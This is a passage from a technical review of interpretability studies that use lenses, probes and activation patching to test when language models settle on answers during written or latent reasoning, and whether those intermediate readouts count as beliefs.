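| Two facts | 44 | 39% | 43% | At most 5% |
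| Deduction and state tracking | 73 | 53% | 63% | At most 5% |
| Ordering objects from clues | 61 | 7% | 5% | 16–20% |

One question asked for the capital of the country that contains the Sydney Opera House. At the question mark, before the model had written "Australia", the top word became "Canberra" at layer 25 with the J-lens and at layer 27 with the logit lens. Across the first three types of question, the median layer at which answers became readable was 24 with the J-lens and 25 or 26 with the logit lens.

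The control makes it unlikely that the lenses were just reading words of the right kind. But Zahedi and colleagues made no edits in this experiment, so we don't know whether the model used the early answer. They also left out the questions the model got wrong, which would show whether a wrong answer can be read just as early and whether the written steps ever correct it.

Kudo and colleagues found almost the opposite in arithmetic. Their problems had five levels of difficulty and single-digit results, and the nine models they tested solved nearly all of them when writing out the steps. They trained a separate linear probe for every token position, layer and variable on 10,000 problems, then tested it on 2,000 others that shared no equations with the first set. These are the best accuracies for Qwen2.5-7B on problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + C, C = 1 + 2; A = ?":

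| Variable | Operations needed | While reading the question | While writing the solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1 | 50.6% | 100% |
| B | 2 | 22.6% | 100% |
| A | 3 | 18.1% | 100% |

An accuracy of 18% is probably close to what a probe would get by always choosing the most common digit, since probes on several other models score almost the same. So the model had partly worked out the single sum while reading, but the probes found no sign of the final answer. They could read it only as the model wrote the solution, typically a few tokens before it appeared in the text. When a problem included a variable that the answer didn't depend on, no probe found that variable's value more than 44% of the time.

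Kudo and colleagues also replaced blocks of hidden states with those from another problem. The final answer often changed to match the other problem when the replaced states were in the written solution, but hardly ever when they were in the question. They conclude that the written steps are faithful to the computation. However, they held the written steps fixed, so the test can't show whether states in the question influence which steps the model writes.

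Their results are compatible with those of Zahedi and colleagues, because a model may find a capital city in one pass through its layers, but three dependent sums are much harder to compute in one pass.

### Eleven languages

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, asked whether early answers also depend on the language. They used three Qwen models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions. The problems were 250 school mathematics questions (MGSM) and the much harder AIME questions, both in eleven languages. They cut each trace after a fraction r of its sentences, made the model answer immediately, and checked whether the correct answer already stood in the visible text. Their *latent reasoning score* gives credit only for answers that don't:

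score = ∫ a(r) · (1 − g(r)) dr, for r from 0 to 1

Here a(r) is the accuracy after the cut, and g(r) is the share of correct cases in which the text already contains the answer. The table shows the average accuracy over all cuts, followed by the latent reasoning score:

| Model | Language | MGSM | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | English | 0.52 / 0.38 | 0.10 / 0.03 |
| 7B | Swahili | 0.10 / 0.08 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
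| 32B | English | 0.75 / 0.53 | 0.18 / 0.06 |
| 32B | Swahili | 0.38 / 0.30 | 0.01 / 0.00 |

Early answers were common on easy problems in English, rarer in Swahili, and almost absent on AIME in every language. Liu and colleagues take the MGSM results to mean that the written reasoning mainly brings out an answer the model has already computed. But with no trace, the model solved only about 20% of the problems in a single attempt in languages such as English and French. The rest of the early accuracy appeared after the model had written some of the trace.

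A correct answer also gets a full score when the visible text already contains most of the solution. If a trace stops at "3x + 8 = 20, so 3x = 12", the answer 4 isn't in the text, but only a division remains. A correct answer at that point isn't evidence that the model had solved the problem before it started writing.

Some of the answers given without a trace came from memory. Liu and colleagues took MGSM problems that a model had solved without a trace and changed one number in each to make the old answer wrong. On 32% of the edited English problems, the 32B model still gave the old answer at least once in ten attempts, although about a tenth of the edits had accidentally left that answer correct. When they reworded the problems instead, the model still solved 81%.

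They also applied the logit lens and found that the correct answer's rank changed across layers in much the same way in all eleven languages. They tracked only the answer's first token, which is usually a single digit in these models, so a high rank is weak evidence that the model has the whole number.

Nemotron-32B, trained with reinforcement learning, had a higher average accuracy on MGSM in English (0.88) but a latent reasoning score of only 0.11. It often wrote the correct answer within the first fifth of its sentences and then kept reasoning. An early answer in such a trace isn't hidden, because it already appears in the text.

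### The logit lens at every step

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, made the broadest attempt to compare the readout with the text. They split traces from nine open models on seven benchmarks into steps, applied the logit lens at the end of each step, and recorded the probability p of the correct answer's token. Their agreement score compares two yes-or-no questions:

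agreement = share of steps t at which [p(t) > 0.3] matches [the text up to step t contains the correct answer]

The average was 61.9%. The lowest figure was 4.4%, for Qwen2.5-32B on ProsQA, a set of planning puzzles, and the highest was 91.6%, for a 7B DeepSeek-R1 distillation on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Li and colleagues conclude that a trace is an unreliable record of when the model formed its answer.

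The score could miss a correct answer that the model has already found. A step usually ends with a full stop or line break, so the next token tends to be a word such as "So" or "Next". In the last layers, the logit lens reads that next token, so the answer should have a low probability there. Middle layers might show the answer, as they did for Zahedi and colleagues, but the definition of the score doesn't specify a layer.

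In an example from Li and colleagues, Qwen2.5-14B derives a lower bound of 16 in one step, where the readout for the answer is 0.00. In the next step it writes "Therefore, the minimum value is 16", and the readout jumps to 1.00. They acknowledge that the lens may capture commitment to the answer's token rather than knowledge of the solution. Other examples are harder to explain this way. In a trace that compares the speeds of five runners, the readout is 0.97 from the first step, and the method description mentions no added prompt that would make the answer the likely next token.

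A readout that never detects anything can also get a good score, because its score depends only on when the text gives the answer. If p stays at zero through a ten-step trace, agreement is 90% when the text gives the answer in step 10 and 10% when it gives the answer in step 2.

The MMLU-Pro results suggest a further problem. Four models scored about 90%, and the other five scored between 13% and 25%. Qwen2.5 scored 90% at 7B and 32B but 19% at 14B. This split may come from how the method matches the answer's text or token rather than from how the models reason.

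Li and colleagues present their threshold of 0.3 as robust because moving it between 0.1 and 0.5 changed average agreement by less than 0.3 percentage points. But changing the threshold would also make little difference for a next-token readout, since p would be close to zero unless the answer was about to appear. The eight models in their check average about 56% agreement, compared with 63% in the main results, and they don't explain the difference.

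### What counts as a "confabulated" step

The most striking number in the paper concerns the mismatches. Li and colleagues sorted them into five overlapping categories, with 168,302 detections in total:

| Category | Condition | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confabulated step | Mismatch, and p changes by less than 0.02 | 58.0% |
| Hidden reasoning | p jumps, but the answer status of the text doesn't change | 19.9% |
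| Contradictory state | The readout and the text disagree with high confidence | 15.5% |
| Silent error correction | Several mismatches, then agreement without a visible correction | 5.2% |
| Premature convergence | The readout reaches the answer at least two steps before the text | 1.4% |

The paper describes the 58.0% as text that the model writes after its answer has stabilised internally. But the condition for a confabulated step doesn't require p to be high. Suppose the text gives the answer in step 3 of 10 and p stays at 0.01 throughout. Steps 3 to 10 are all mismatches, because the text contains the answer and the readout doesn't show it. Since p is flat, all eight count as confabulated, although the readout never indicated that the model had committed to an answer.

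Several results in the appendices suggest that this happens often. Gemma 3 27B compresses its output probabilities so much that the other detectors never fired, and all 5,880 of its mismatches counted as confabulated. Across all models, 85.4% of confabulated steps came from traces without premature convergence. On MMLU-Pro, the share was 99.4%, and the answer typically appeared in the text before it appeared in the readout.

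If the readout doesn't reach the answer at least two steps before the text does, few steps can have a high p before the answer is written. Most flat mismatches in such traces must then come after the text has given the answer, while p is still low. The exception is traces that never state the correct answer, where p could be high throughout. Li and colleagues don't report how many steps are of each kind.

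They examined 1,704 confabulated steps from 314 problems, where p averaged 0.85, so steps with a flat, high readout do exist. They call this sample representative, but it is less than 2% of the total, and the claim is hard to reconcile with the results for Gemma and MMLU-Pro unless the detector has a condition missing from the published list. They also emphasise that the model's preferred answer never changed during these steps, but that is close to true by definition because they selected steps where p barely moved.

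The 58.0% is therefore the share of detections with a flat readout, whether high or low. It doesn't measure how often models keep writing after they have settled on an answer, because the condition sets no minimum value of p.

The same problem affects the comparison of Qwen2.5 models with their DeepSeek-R1 distillations. Average agreement changed by −0.5 percentage points at 7B, +5.6 at 14B and −10.6 at 32B, but the drop at 32B shrinks to 1.2 points without MMLU-Pro. The mix of categories changed more clearly. At 32B, confabulated steps fell from 57.6% to 37.4% of detections, while contradictory states rose from 7.1% to 28.9%. Reasoning training evidently changed the readouts, but we can't say what the change means for the traces without knowing how many of the flat readouts were low.

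### Cross-checks on the lens

Li and colleagues compared the logit lens with two other readouts. One of them, Patchscopes, inserts a hidden state into another prompt and has the model put it into words. It agreed with the lens on about 75% of 8,864 steps, and in nearly all the other cases it found the answer when the lens didn't. Li and colleagues therefore call the lens conservative. This is a disadvantage for their purpose, because if the lens misses an answer that the text has already stated, the miss can itself create a mismatch.

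Tuned lenses agreed with the logit lens on at least 99.2% of steps in four combinations of model and benchmark. This agreement makes errors from mismatched coordinates less likely, but it doesn't address the main problem, because both lenses target the next token.

To see whether the answer's direction in the hidden state affects the output, they removed it at the last position:

h_new = h − α · (h · d) · d

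Here d is the answer token's direction in the unembedding matrix, scaled to length 1. Setting α to 1 removes the component along d, and setting it to 10 reverses that component and makes it nine times as large. The researchers tried values from 1 to 10 and reported the one that changed the answer's probability most. In the 32B DeepSeek-R1 distillation, this switched up to 11 of 20 ProsQA answers (55%) between right and wrong. On GPQA-Diamond, the effect was at most 10%.

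At strengths of 5 and 10, some outputs broke down into repeated pieces of the answer word, and a broken answer counts as a change from right to wrong. The paper reports no comparison with a push of the same size in a random direction. The experiment shows that a strong push along the answer's direction can disrupt the output, but not that the model had committed to the answer.

### When is the remaining text idle?

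Removing or changing text tests more directly whether it matters. Li and colleagues took 2,088 traces in which only the confabulation detector fired strongly. They cut each trace at the confabulated step with the highest p and made the model answer, then repeated this with a cut at a random step. Accuracy was 7.8 percentage points higher with the cut at the confabulated step than at a random step, but only 2.8 points higher than with a cut one or two steps away. This second advantage reached 8.0 points on logical deduction puzzles but was absent on MATH-500 and GPQA-Diamond.

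Choosing the highest p favours points where the model is ready to answer, so some advantage over a random cut is unsurprising. Neither comparison is with the complete trace, so neither shows how much the removed text helped.

A second test kept the whole trace but replaced one step with text of the same length from another problem. Replacing a confabulated step lowered accuracy by 0.2 points, indistinguishable from zero, while replacing a neighbouring or random step lowered it by about 2. This is the paper's best evidence that some steps are unnecessary, though it also shows that few single steps have much effect on accuracy. On the logic dataset PrOntoQA, replacing a confabulated step lowered accuracy by 8.8 points, so the label doesn't guarantee that a step is unnecessary.

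Other researchers measure commitment by the answer the model scores highest, not by a trained probe. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) defines commitment using the model's probabilities over a fixed set of answers. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, used answer scores at the end of each step and found that models often switch from unstable answers to a stable one within a single step, well before the reasoning ends. Later steps left the answer's probability unchanged, and stopping at the switch shortened traces by up to 55% with negligible loss of performance.

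A probe can succeed long before the model would give the right answer. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) found that probes could read carries along the trace, but the answers the model gave when asked directly usually became stably correct only near the end. A probe's early success therefore doesn't show that the text in between contributes nothing to the answer.

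The case that reasoning text is idle is therefore strongest when the model would give its final answer if stopped at that point or any later one. This seems common for recall questions. In one MMLU trace about the term "New World Order", the probe gave option B more than 90% confidence from the first step, while DeepSeek-R1 went through all four options three times.

An unchanging answer doesn't prove that the text had no purpose, because a check that finds no mistake also leaves the answer unchanged. If a model checks twenty solutions and corrects one, the other nineteen checks will seem useless. Boppana and colleagues describe a trace in which DeepSeek-R1 corrected its answer to a question about a line of Python code. The probe's confidence in the wrong option had risen to 90%, and stopping the trace then would have kept the mistake. At step 38, the model identified a difference between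 Python 2 and Python 3 and switched to the correct option.

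## Does the model use what the readouts show, and is it a belief?

Saying that a layer "has" an answer can mean that the hidden state contains information about it, that a lens can display this information, or that later computation depends on it. Each claim needs its own evidence. GPT-NeoX-20B, for example, used information about a sum's operator more than twenty layers before the logit lens displayed it. With the prompt about Dallas, the lens displayed Texas at the last token, but swapping it there rarely changed the answer. In the J-space experiments, all three claims often held, since swapping a displayed concept usually changed the answer.

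### Reasoning in six unwritten vectors

In a written solution, the text can pass an intermediate result on to later tokens, which makes it hard to tell what the hidden states contribute. Some small models, such as those trained with a method called CODI, avoid this problem by reasoning without writing. After the question, a CODI model makes six extra passes before it answers. After each pass, a small network adjusts the last hidden state, and the model takes the resulting *latent vector*, rather than a token, as its next input (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, 2026). During training, the same model also learns to write out solutions, and its hidden state just before answering without a written solution is trained to match the one just before answering with one.

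Researchers trained a CODI version of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and tested it on 1,000 word problems built from 20 templates. In one problem, a team of 3 recruits 5 new members, and then each member recruits 2 more people. The solution is 3 + 5 = 8, then 8 × 2 = 16, then 8 + 16 = 24. The logit lens showed 8 at the third latent vector and 16 at the fifth. Most other readouts had low probabilities and were hard to interpret. The final answer, 24, didn't appear, probably because the written solutions used in training left out the last step.

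To find out whether the model used these numbers, the experimenters replaced one vector at a time with an average vector from other prompts:

| Prompts that supplied the average | Third or fifth vector | Any other vector |
|---|---|---|
| Same intermediate values | Accuracy unchanged | Accuracy unchanged |
| Different intermediate values | Accuracy clearly lower | Accuracy unchanged |

The lens and patching both locate the intermediate results in the same vectors. The third and fifth vectors affected the answer mainly through those results, since replacing them with an average from unrelated prompts worked just as well if the intermediate values matched. Random vectors in the last two positions did not make the answers worse.

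A stricter test is whether a new value produces the matching new answer. For example, if the fifth vector in the team problem came from prompts where the second result was 20, the answer should change from 24 to 28. The answer changed to match much more often than with a random vector, but still not very often. One reason is that the model could still use the question to partly solve the problem. When the experimenters averaged away the numbers in the question, the model almost never answered correctly. Restoring its latent vectors raised accuracy to about 20%, compared with 55% normally. The vectors therefore carry information that the model uses, but most of its success also depends on the question.

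The lens and patching provide different information when the model gets a problem wrong. The correct intermediate values still had high probabilities in the lens readouts, so the model had the right numbers and failed at some later point. A monitor that used only the lens would have indicated that the model was solving the problem correctly.

A follow-up applied tuned lenses to the same model and reported that they showed the final answer where the logit lens didn't. If so, the vectors would contain the answer, but the logit lens would miss it. However, the follow-up used the team problem as its example and gave the answer as 10, when the correct answer is 24. The 10 might be what the model wrote, or it might come from adding 8 and 2. It appeared with a lens trained on vectors 1, 3 and 5, but not with one trained on only 3 and 5. Over many problems, the supposed final answer appeared most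 often at vectors 2 and 4, although in the example it appeared at the odd ones. The follow-up seems to count from zero, so vectors 2 and 4 are probably the third and fifth vectors of the patching experiment. Without an intervention on the 10, we can't tell whether the model had computed it or the tuned lens had supplied it.

### Readable solutions and unnecessary vectors

Dilgren and Wiegreffe tested whether such models need their latent vectors at all. They ended the silent phase early in GPT-2 small versions of CODI and a similar method, Coconut, and checked whether the answer stayed the same. On GSM8K problems, the models typically needed between half and two-thirds of their vectors. On two sets of logic puzzles, the models nearly always gave the same answer with no vectors. Coconut's developers had interpreted its readouts on such puzzles as a search through possible solutions, but the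 model evidently doesn't need that search to answer.

For the arithmetic problems, Dilgren and Wiegreffe looked for whole solutions in the logit lens's top ten tokens at each vector. They worked backwards from the answer and required each number either to come from the question or to appear earlier than the result computed from it. They found such a solution in 71% of the problems that CODI answered correctly and 24% of those it got wrong. The figures for Coconut were 93% and 36%.

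These rates are less impressive for short problems, because a two-step solution needs only one intermediate number to appear among the top tokens. CODI's rate fell from 85% for two steps to 20% for five. As a control, Dilgren and Wiegreffe searched for solutions to other problems and found them at most 7% of the time. But the numbers in those solutions usually weren't in the question, so the rule that admits question numbers helped much less in finding them. Searching for incorrect combinations of the question's numbers would have been a harder control.

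### Step by step, or only the last steps?

A more controlled study comes from Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, who trained three-layer CODI models on chains of arithmetic with known intermediate values:

s_1 = x_1, and s_t = (s_{t−1} · x_t + 1) mod 50

"Mod 50" means the remainder after division by 50. With the inputs 6, 9 and 4, the intermediate value s_2 is 55 mod 50 = 5, and the answer s_3 is 5 · 4 + 1 = 21.

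In these two-step problems, the logit lens showed s_2 at all six latent vectors, with an average probability between 0.36 and 0.71. Liang and Pan then paired problems with the same last input but different values of s_2, and copied the state at one position from one problem's run into the other's. In a separate test, they let the answer position attend to only one of the latent vectors or the markers around them.

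| Position | Copying the state produces the other problem's answer | Accuracy when only this position stays visible |
|---|---|---|
| Start marker | 90.1% | 4.9% |
| Vector 1 | 80.1% | 87% |
| Vector 2 | 71.5% | 97% |
| Vector 5 | 0.5% | 47% |
| Vector 6 | 0% | 28% |

So the lens can read s_2 at vector 6, yet changing it there doesn't change the answer. The late copies can still be useful, since the last column shows that the model answers correctly almost half the time with vector 5 alone. Copying a state into vector 5 probably has so little effect because vectors 1 to 4 still hold the original value. A change to vector 1 spreads further, since the model computes each vector from the one before. An intervention that leaves the answer unchanged may therefore have changed only a redundant copy. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (Chang, Bai and colleagues) also describes early latent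 vectors as critical.

Unlike the earlier inputs, the last input, x_3, reached the answer position directly through attention. Correcting a wrong x_3 at the answer position after the second layer always restored the answer, while correcting it in the latent vectors never did. The model therefore prepared s_2 in the latent vectors and combined it with x_3 only at the end.

In most of the three-step models, both intermediate values appeared in order. From four steps onward, the lens showed only the last one or two, even in chains of 31 steps. Using more latent vectors, up to 20, didn't make the visible chain longer.

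The arithmetic of the task explains how a model can succeed this way. Multiplying by 25 and taking the remainder after division by 50 gives 0 for every even number and 25 for every odd one, so 50 possible values shrink to two. In general, if d is the greatest common divisor of x_t and 50, then d different earlier values lead to the same result. For 29 of the 49 possible inputs, d is greater than 1 and the step loses information. In a long chain, one of the last few steps will usually have erased much of what came before, so the model needs only a rough summary of the earlier steps.

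With a prime such as 41 in place of 50, no step erases anything, and the answer depends on every input. Accuracy then dropped sharply, and the last intermediate value also disappeared from the readout. Since the models mostly failed at the task, the missing value isn't evidence of a hidden method that the lens missed. Liang and Pan found the same pattern with chains of arbitrary lookup functions, where they could control how many functions merged different values. Whether a lens shows step-by-step work in these models therefore depends on whether the task requires such work and whether the model has learned to do it.

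These results may not carry over to other models that reason silently. CODI models learn partly from written steps, and the readable pattern disappeared when Liang and Pan removed both the training on written solutions and the matching of hidden states. A model that learned to reason silently without written examples might be much harder to read.

### Moving one state out of a written solution

Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, tested what a single hidden state from a written trace can do by itself. They had each model answer the 1,319 GSM8K test questions twice, once with written steps and once with an instruction to give only the final number. They copied the hidden state at one token of the written solution into the same layer at the last position of the number-only prompt, and let the model continue from there.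 They repeated this for every token of the solution and about half of the layers.

| Condition | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Written steps | 84.6% | 89.2% |
| Direct answer | 8.7% | 19.8% |
| Direct answer with one copied state, best layer | 32.7% (layer 17) | 35.3% (layer 28) |
| Direct answer with one copied state, worst layer | 18.2% (layer 5) | 24.4% (layer 7) |

States at words led to a correct answer more often than states at mathematical symbols. The rate for verbs was 41.8% in Llama and 47.4% in Qwen, compared with 13.2% and 11.5% for the numbers in a calculation. Mehrafarin and colleagues conclude that individual states of a trace can contain enough information to solve the problem, even when the trace ends in a wrong answer.

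The result for Qwen has a simpler explanation. Qwen 2.5 7B has 28 layers, so its best layer is also its last. Changing the last layer's output can only change the first token the model writes. After that, the model works from the question, the instruction and this one token. The copied state can't have transferred a stored solution at this layer, yet accuracy still rose from 19.8% to 35.3%. This is probably because a first word such as a name or verb begins a sentence, and the model then continues explaining instead of giving only a number.

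Much of the effect in Llama may have the same cause, though a state copied into layer 17 can carry more than one word. Llama's answer was right 62.5% of the time when a copied state led it to write a full worked solution, but only 10.8% of the time when it wrote just an answer. States at verbs produced full solutions in 30.4% of cases, which helps explain why they did so well, while states at numbers mostly led to short answers. States from the first quarter of the trace were also the most effective. When the model had enough room to write, the best single location in that quarter was enough for 71% to 80% of the questions, although the original solution had barely begun by then.

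To test whether the content of the states mattered, Mehrafarin and colleagues replaced about 65,000 successful copies with random vectors of the same length. Only 20.7% still led to the right answer, which rules out a general disturbance as the main cause. But the copied states might still work by making the model explain its steps, which a random vector would rarely do. A better control would use states from the solution to a different problem. If those worked nearly as well, the effect of the copied state would mostly be to make the model show its work.

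The better evidence for a stored answer comes from outputs shorter than 25 tokens, which leave little room for new reasoning. Among these outputs, states from the last quarter of the trace did best, but reaching their highest coverage required searching at least 50 combinations of token and layer. For more than 99% of questions, some copied state produced the right answer, but the same caution applies because a 150-token solution and 16 layers give each question 2,400 tries.

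In *From Reasoning to Answer*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested whether a final answer depends on the states in the trace before it. They used three models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, all trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions. The models answered pairs of questions, such as "Considering sides of pentagon, which is correct: 5 or 6?" and the same question about a hexagon. The researchers aligned the two traces so that both stated their conclusion at the same position, then copied the state at the concluding number from one run into the other.

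They measured the effect on the gap between the two answers' scores, on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means the gap fully matches the other run. The effect reached about 0.5 in their main example. If "5" leads by 6 points in one run and "6" leads by 6 points in the other, a value of 0.5 leaves the two answers tied. The abstract's claim that such changes "can reliably alter the final answers" is therefore somewhat strong, but half of the full effect is still large for a change to one token's state.

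Changing the concluding number had less and less effect in the later layers, while changing the state just before the answer began to have an effect at about the same depth. This timing suggests that the middle layers pass the number from the trace to the answer. Because the number was already written in the trace, the result shows that the model uses its written conclusion. It doesn't show that a belief formed before the conclusion was written, which would be necessary for early readouts of the final answer to count as beliefs.

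### The hard decision layer

Some researchers have used readouts alone to infer when a model commits to an answer. According to *The Hard Decision Layer*, published in July 2026, a model commits to a multiple-choice answer at one fixed layer. The researchers tested four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters on 100 questions from each of four benchmarks. They used the logit lens to rank the answer letters A to D at every layer. The "hard decision layer" is the one where the average rank of the model's final answer improves most.

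Every model has, by definition, a layer where the improvement is largest, but in Qwen3-4B the change at that layer is both abrupt and final. At layer 25 of 36, the chosen letter's average rank jumped from above 2 to almost exactly 1. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday knowledge questions, the readout's accuracy rose from 26%, about the level of guessing, to 87%, close to the model's final accuracy of 86%.

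Llama-3.1-8B fits the description much less well. Its hard decision layer was usually layer 18 of 32, but on MMLU-Pro the letter it eventually chose still had an average rank of 1.97 at that layer, compared with 2.5 for a random letter. On QASC, a set of science questions, the readout was right 59% of the time after this layer and 74% at the output. Many answers must have changed in between, so removing the later layers, as the paper suggests for efficiency, would reduce accuracy substantially.

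The paper's tests varied the number of options, replaced letters with Arabic or Roman numerals, and fine-tuned two of the models. Accuracy jumped at the same layer in nearly every case, which is good evidence that the pattern is stable. But none of these tests changed a hidden state, so they can't show that the model's answer is fixed at that layer. The jump could also occur because the answer changes there from a form the logit lens can't read into one it can. Either way, accuracy before the jump would be at chance.

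Patching could separate these possibilities. If the model commits to an answer at layer 25, copying the answer state from another question into the last position just above that layer should carry over the other answer, and changing the options at earlier positions should no longer matter. If a probe could already predict the chosen letter from layers far below 25, layer 25 would mark where the answer becomes readable, not where the model commits to it. Skipping the later layers, as Csordás and colleagues did, would show whether those layers matter, but not which information they use. The experiments cover only direct answers. In a brief look at worked solutions to GSM8K problems, the pattern was weaker, although the top token tended to settle around layer 25 in Qwen.

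### Four standards for a belief

Suppose that a lens displays an intermediate result and that patching shows the model uses it. Whether it deserves to be called a belief is partly a philosophical question. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four criteria, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

| Criterion | What it requires |
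|---|---|
| Accuracy | The representation is mostly right about things the model should know |
| Coherence | It gives consistent results for rephrased, negated and combined sentences |
| Uniformity | The same way of decoding it works across subjects |
| Use | It guides what the model does |

Herrmann and Levinstein reject a common argument that a system trained to predict the next token can't have beliefs. Training sets a goal, and tracking the truth may be a good way to reach it. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, and we still form true beliefs about some things. They don't claim that language models have beliefs. If nothing inside a model meets the criteria well, they think it probably isn't useful to say the model has beliefs.

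Their criteria concern representations of whether a sentence is true, which is a problem for a layerwise readout because it ranks tokens. A readout of "4" after "3x = 12, so x =" amounts to a claim that x equals 4, but a readout of "the" or "Wait" can't be true or false. The word "belief" can therefore apply at most to positions where the context turns a token into a statement.

At those positions, accuracy is often good in late layers and poor in early ones. Herrmann and Levinstein warn against relying on accuracy alone, since many other properties correlate with truth in a test set, such as being easy to verify online. In earlier work, they tested probes that detected true statements with more than 80% accuracy. When they added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. A lens that shows the right number on word problems from one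 template could fail in a similar way.

Nobody has tested the coherence of intermediate readouts in much depth. The softmax function makes the probabilities in a readout add up to 1, whether or not the model treats related statements consistently. It also means that a higher probability for "4" leaves less for "four", even though they mean the same thing. A proper test would check whether the same layer supports "x = 4" after "3x = 12", after "12 = 3x" and after "x is not 5, so x =", and whether changing the value in one context had matching effects in the others. Coherence alone wouldn't be enough to show that a readout is a belief, because a representation of what most people believe could be just as coherent.

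The logit lens applies the same matrix to every subject, but the model may not store every subject in a form that suits this matrix. The J-space swaps, for example, worked for most countries but none of the numbers. The tuned lenses trained on CODI's latent vectors didn't work on its other hidden states.

There is good evidence that the model uses what some readouts show. The third and fifth vectors in CODI affect the answer through the numbers they contain, and Claude's later layers carried an inserted number through the rest of a calculation. The right number can also be read from Liang and Pan's sixth vector, but it doesn't determine the answer. No one has tested whether the model uses what is read out at the hard decision layer. Ablating an answer's direction in a trace is weak evidence of use if the ablation is strong enough to break the output.

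### For and against the word

Some intermediate states might be called beliefs because they guide what the model does and can change before it acts. In the running example, "10" ranks first at a middle layer and "4" at the last. If later attention layers bring in more of the text, the change can resemble a response to new evidence. People's beliefs are also imperfectly accurate and coherent, so a state that doesn't fully meet the criteria might still be a belief.

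One argument against calling these states beliefs is that the model computes the state at each position and layer in a single pass and never goes back to correct it, even if it finds a mistake fifty tokens later. Changing one's mind in the ordinary sense is closer to what happens over many tokens, when a model writes "Wait" and then gives a different answer.

Another difficulty is that every lens ranks tokens, even when the state contains nothing that tokens could express. An apparent early opinion may therefore be a default. For example, this may be true of the common words that Gupta and colleagues found in early layers. A rational believer also wouldn't show the predictable biases that Belrose and colleagues found in the logit lens.

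Even a state that passes a causal test may guide only part of what the model does. After researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in Claude's J-space, the model named the wrong language when asked but continued the passage in Spanish. We would normally expect someone who believed a text was in French to continue it in French.
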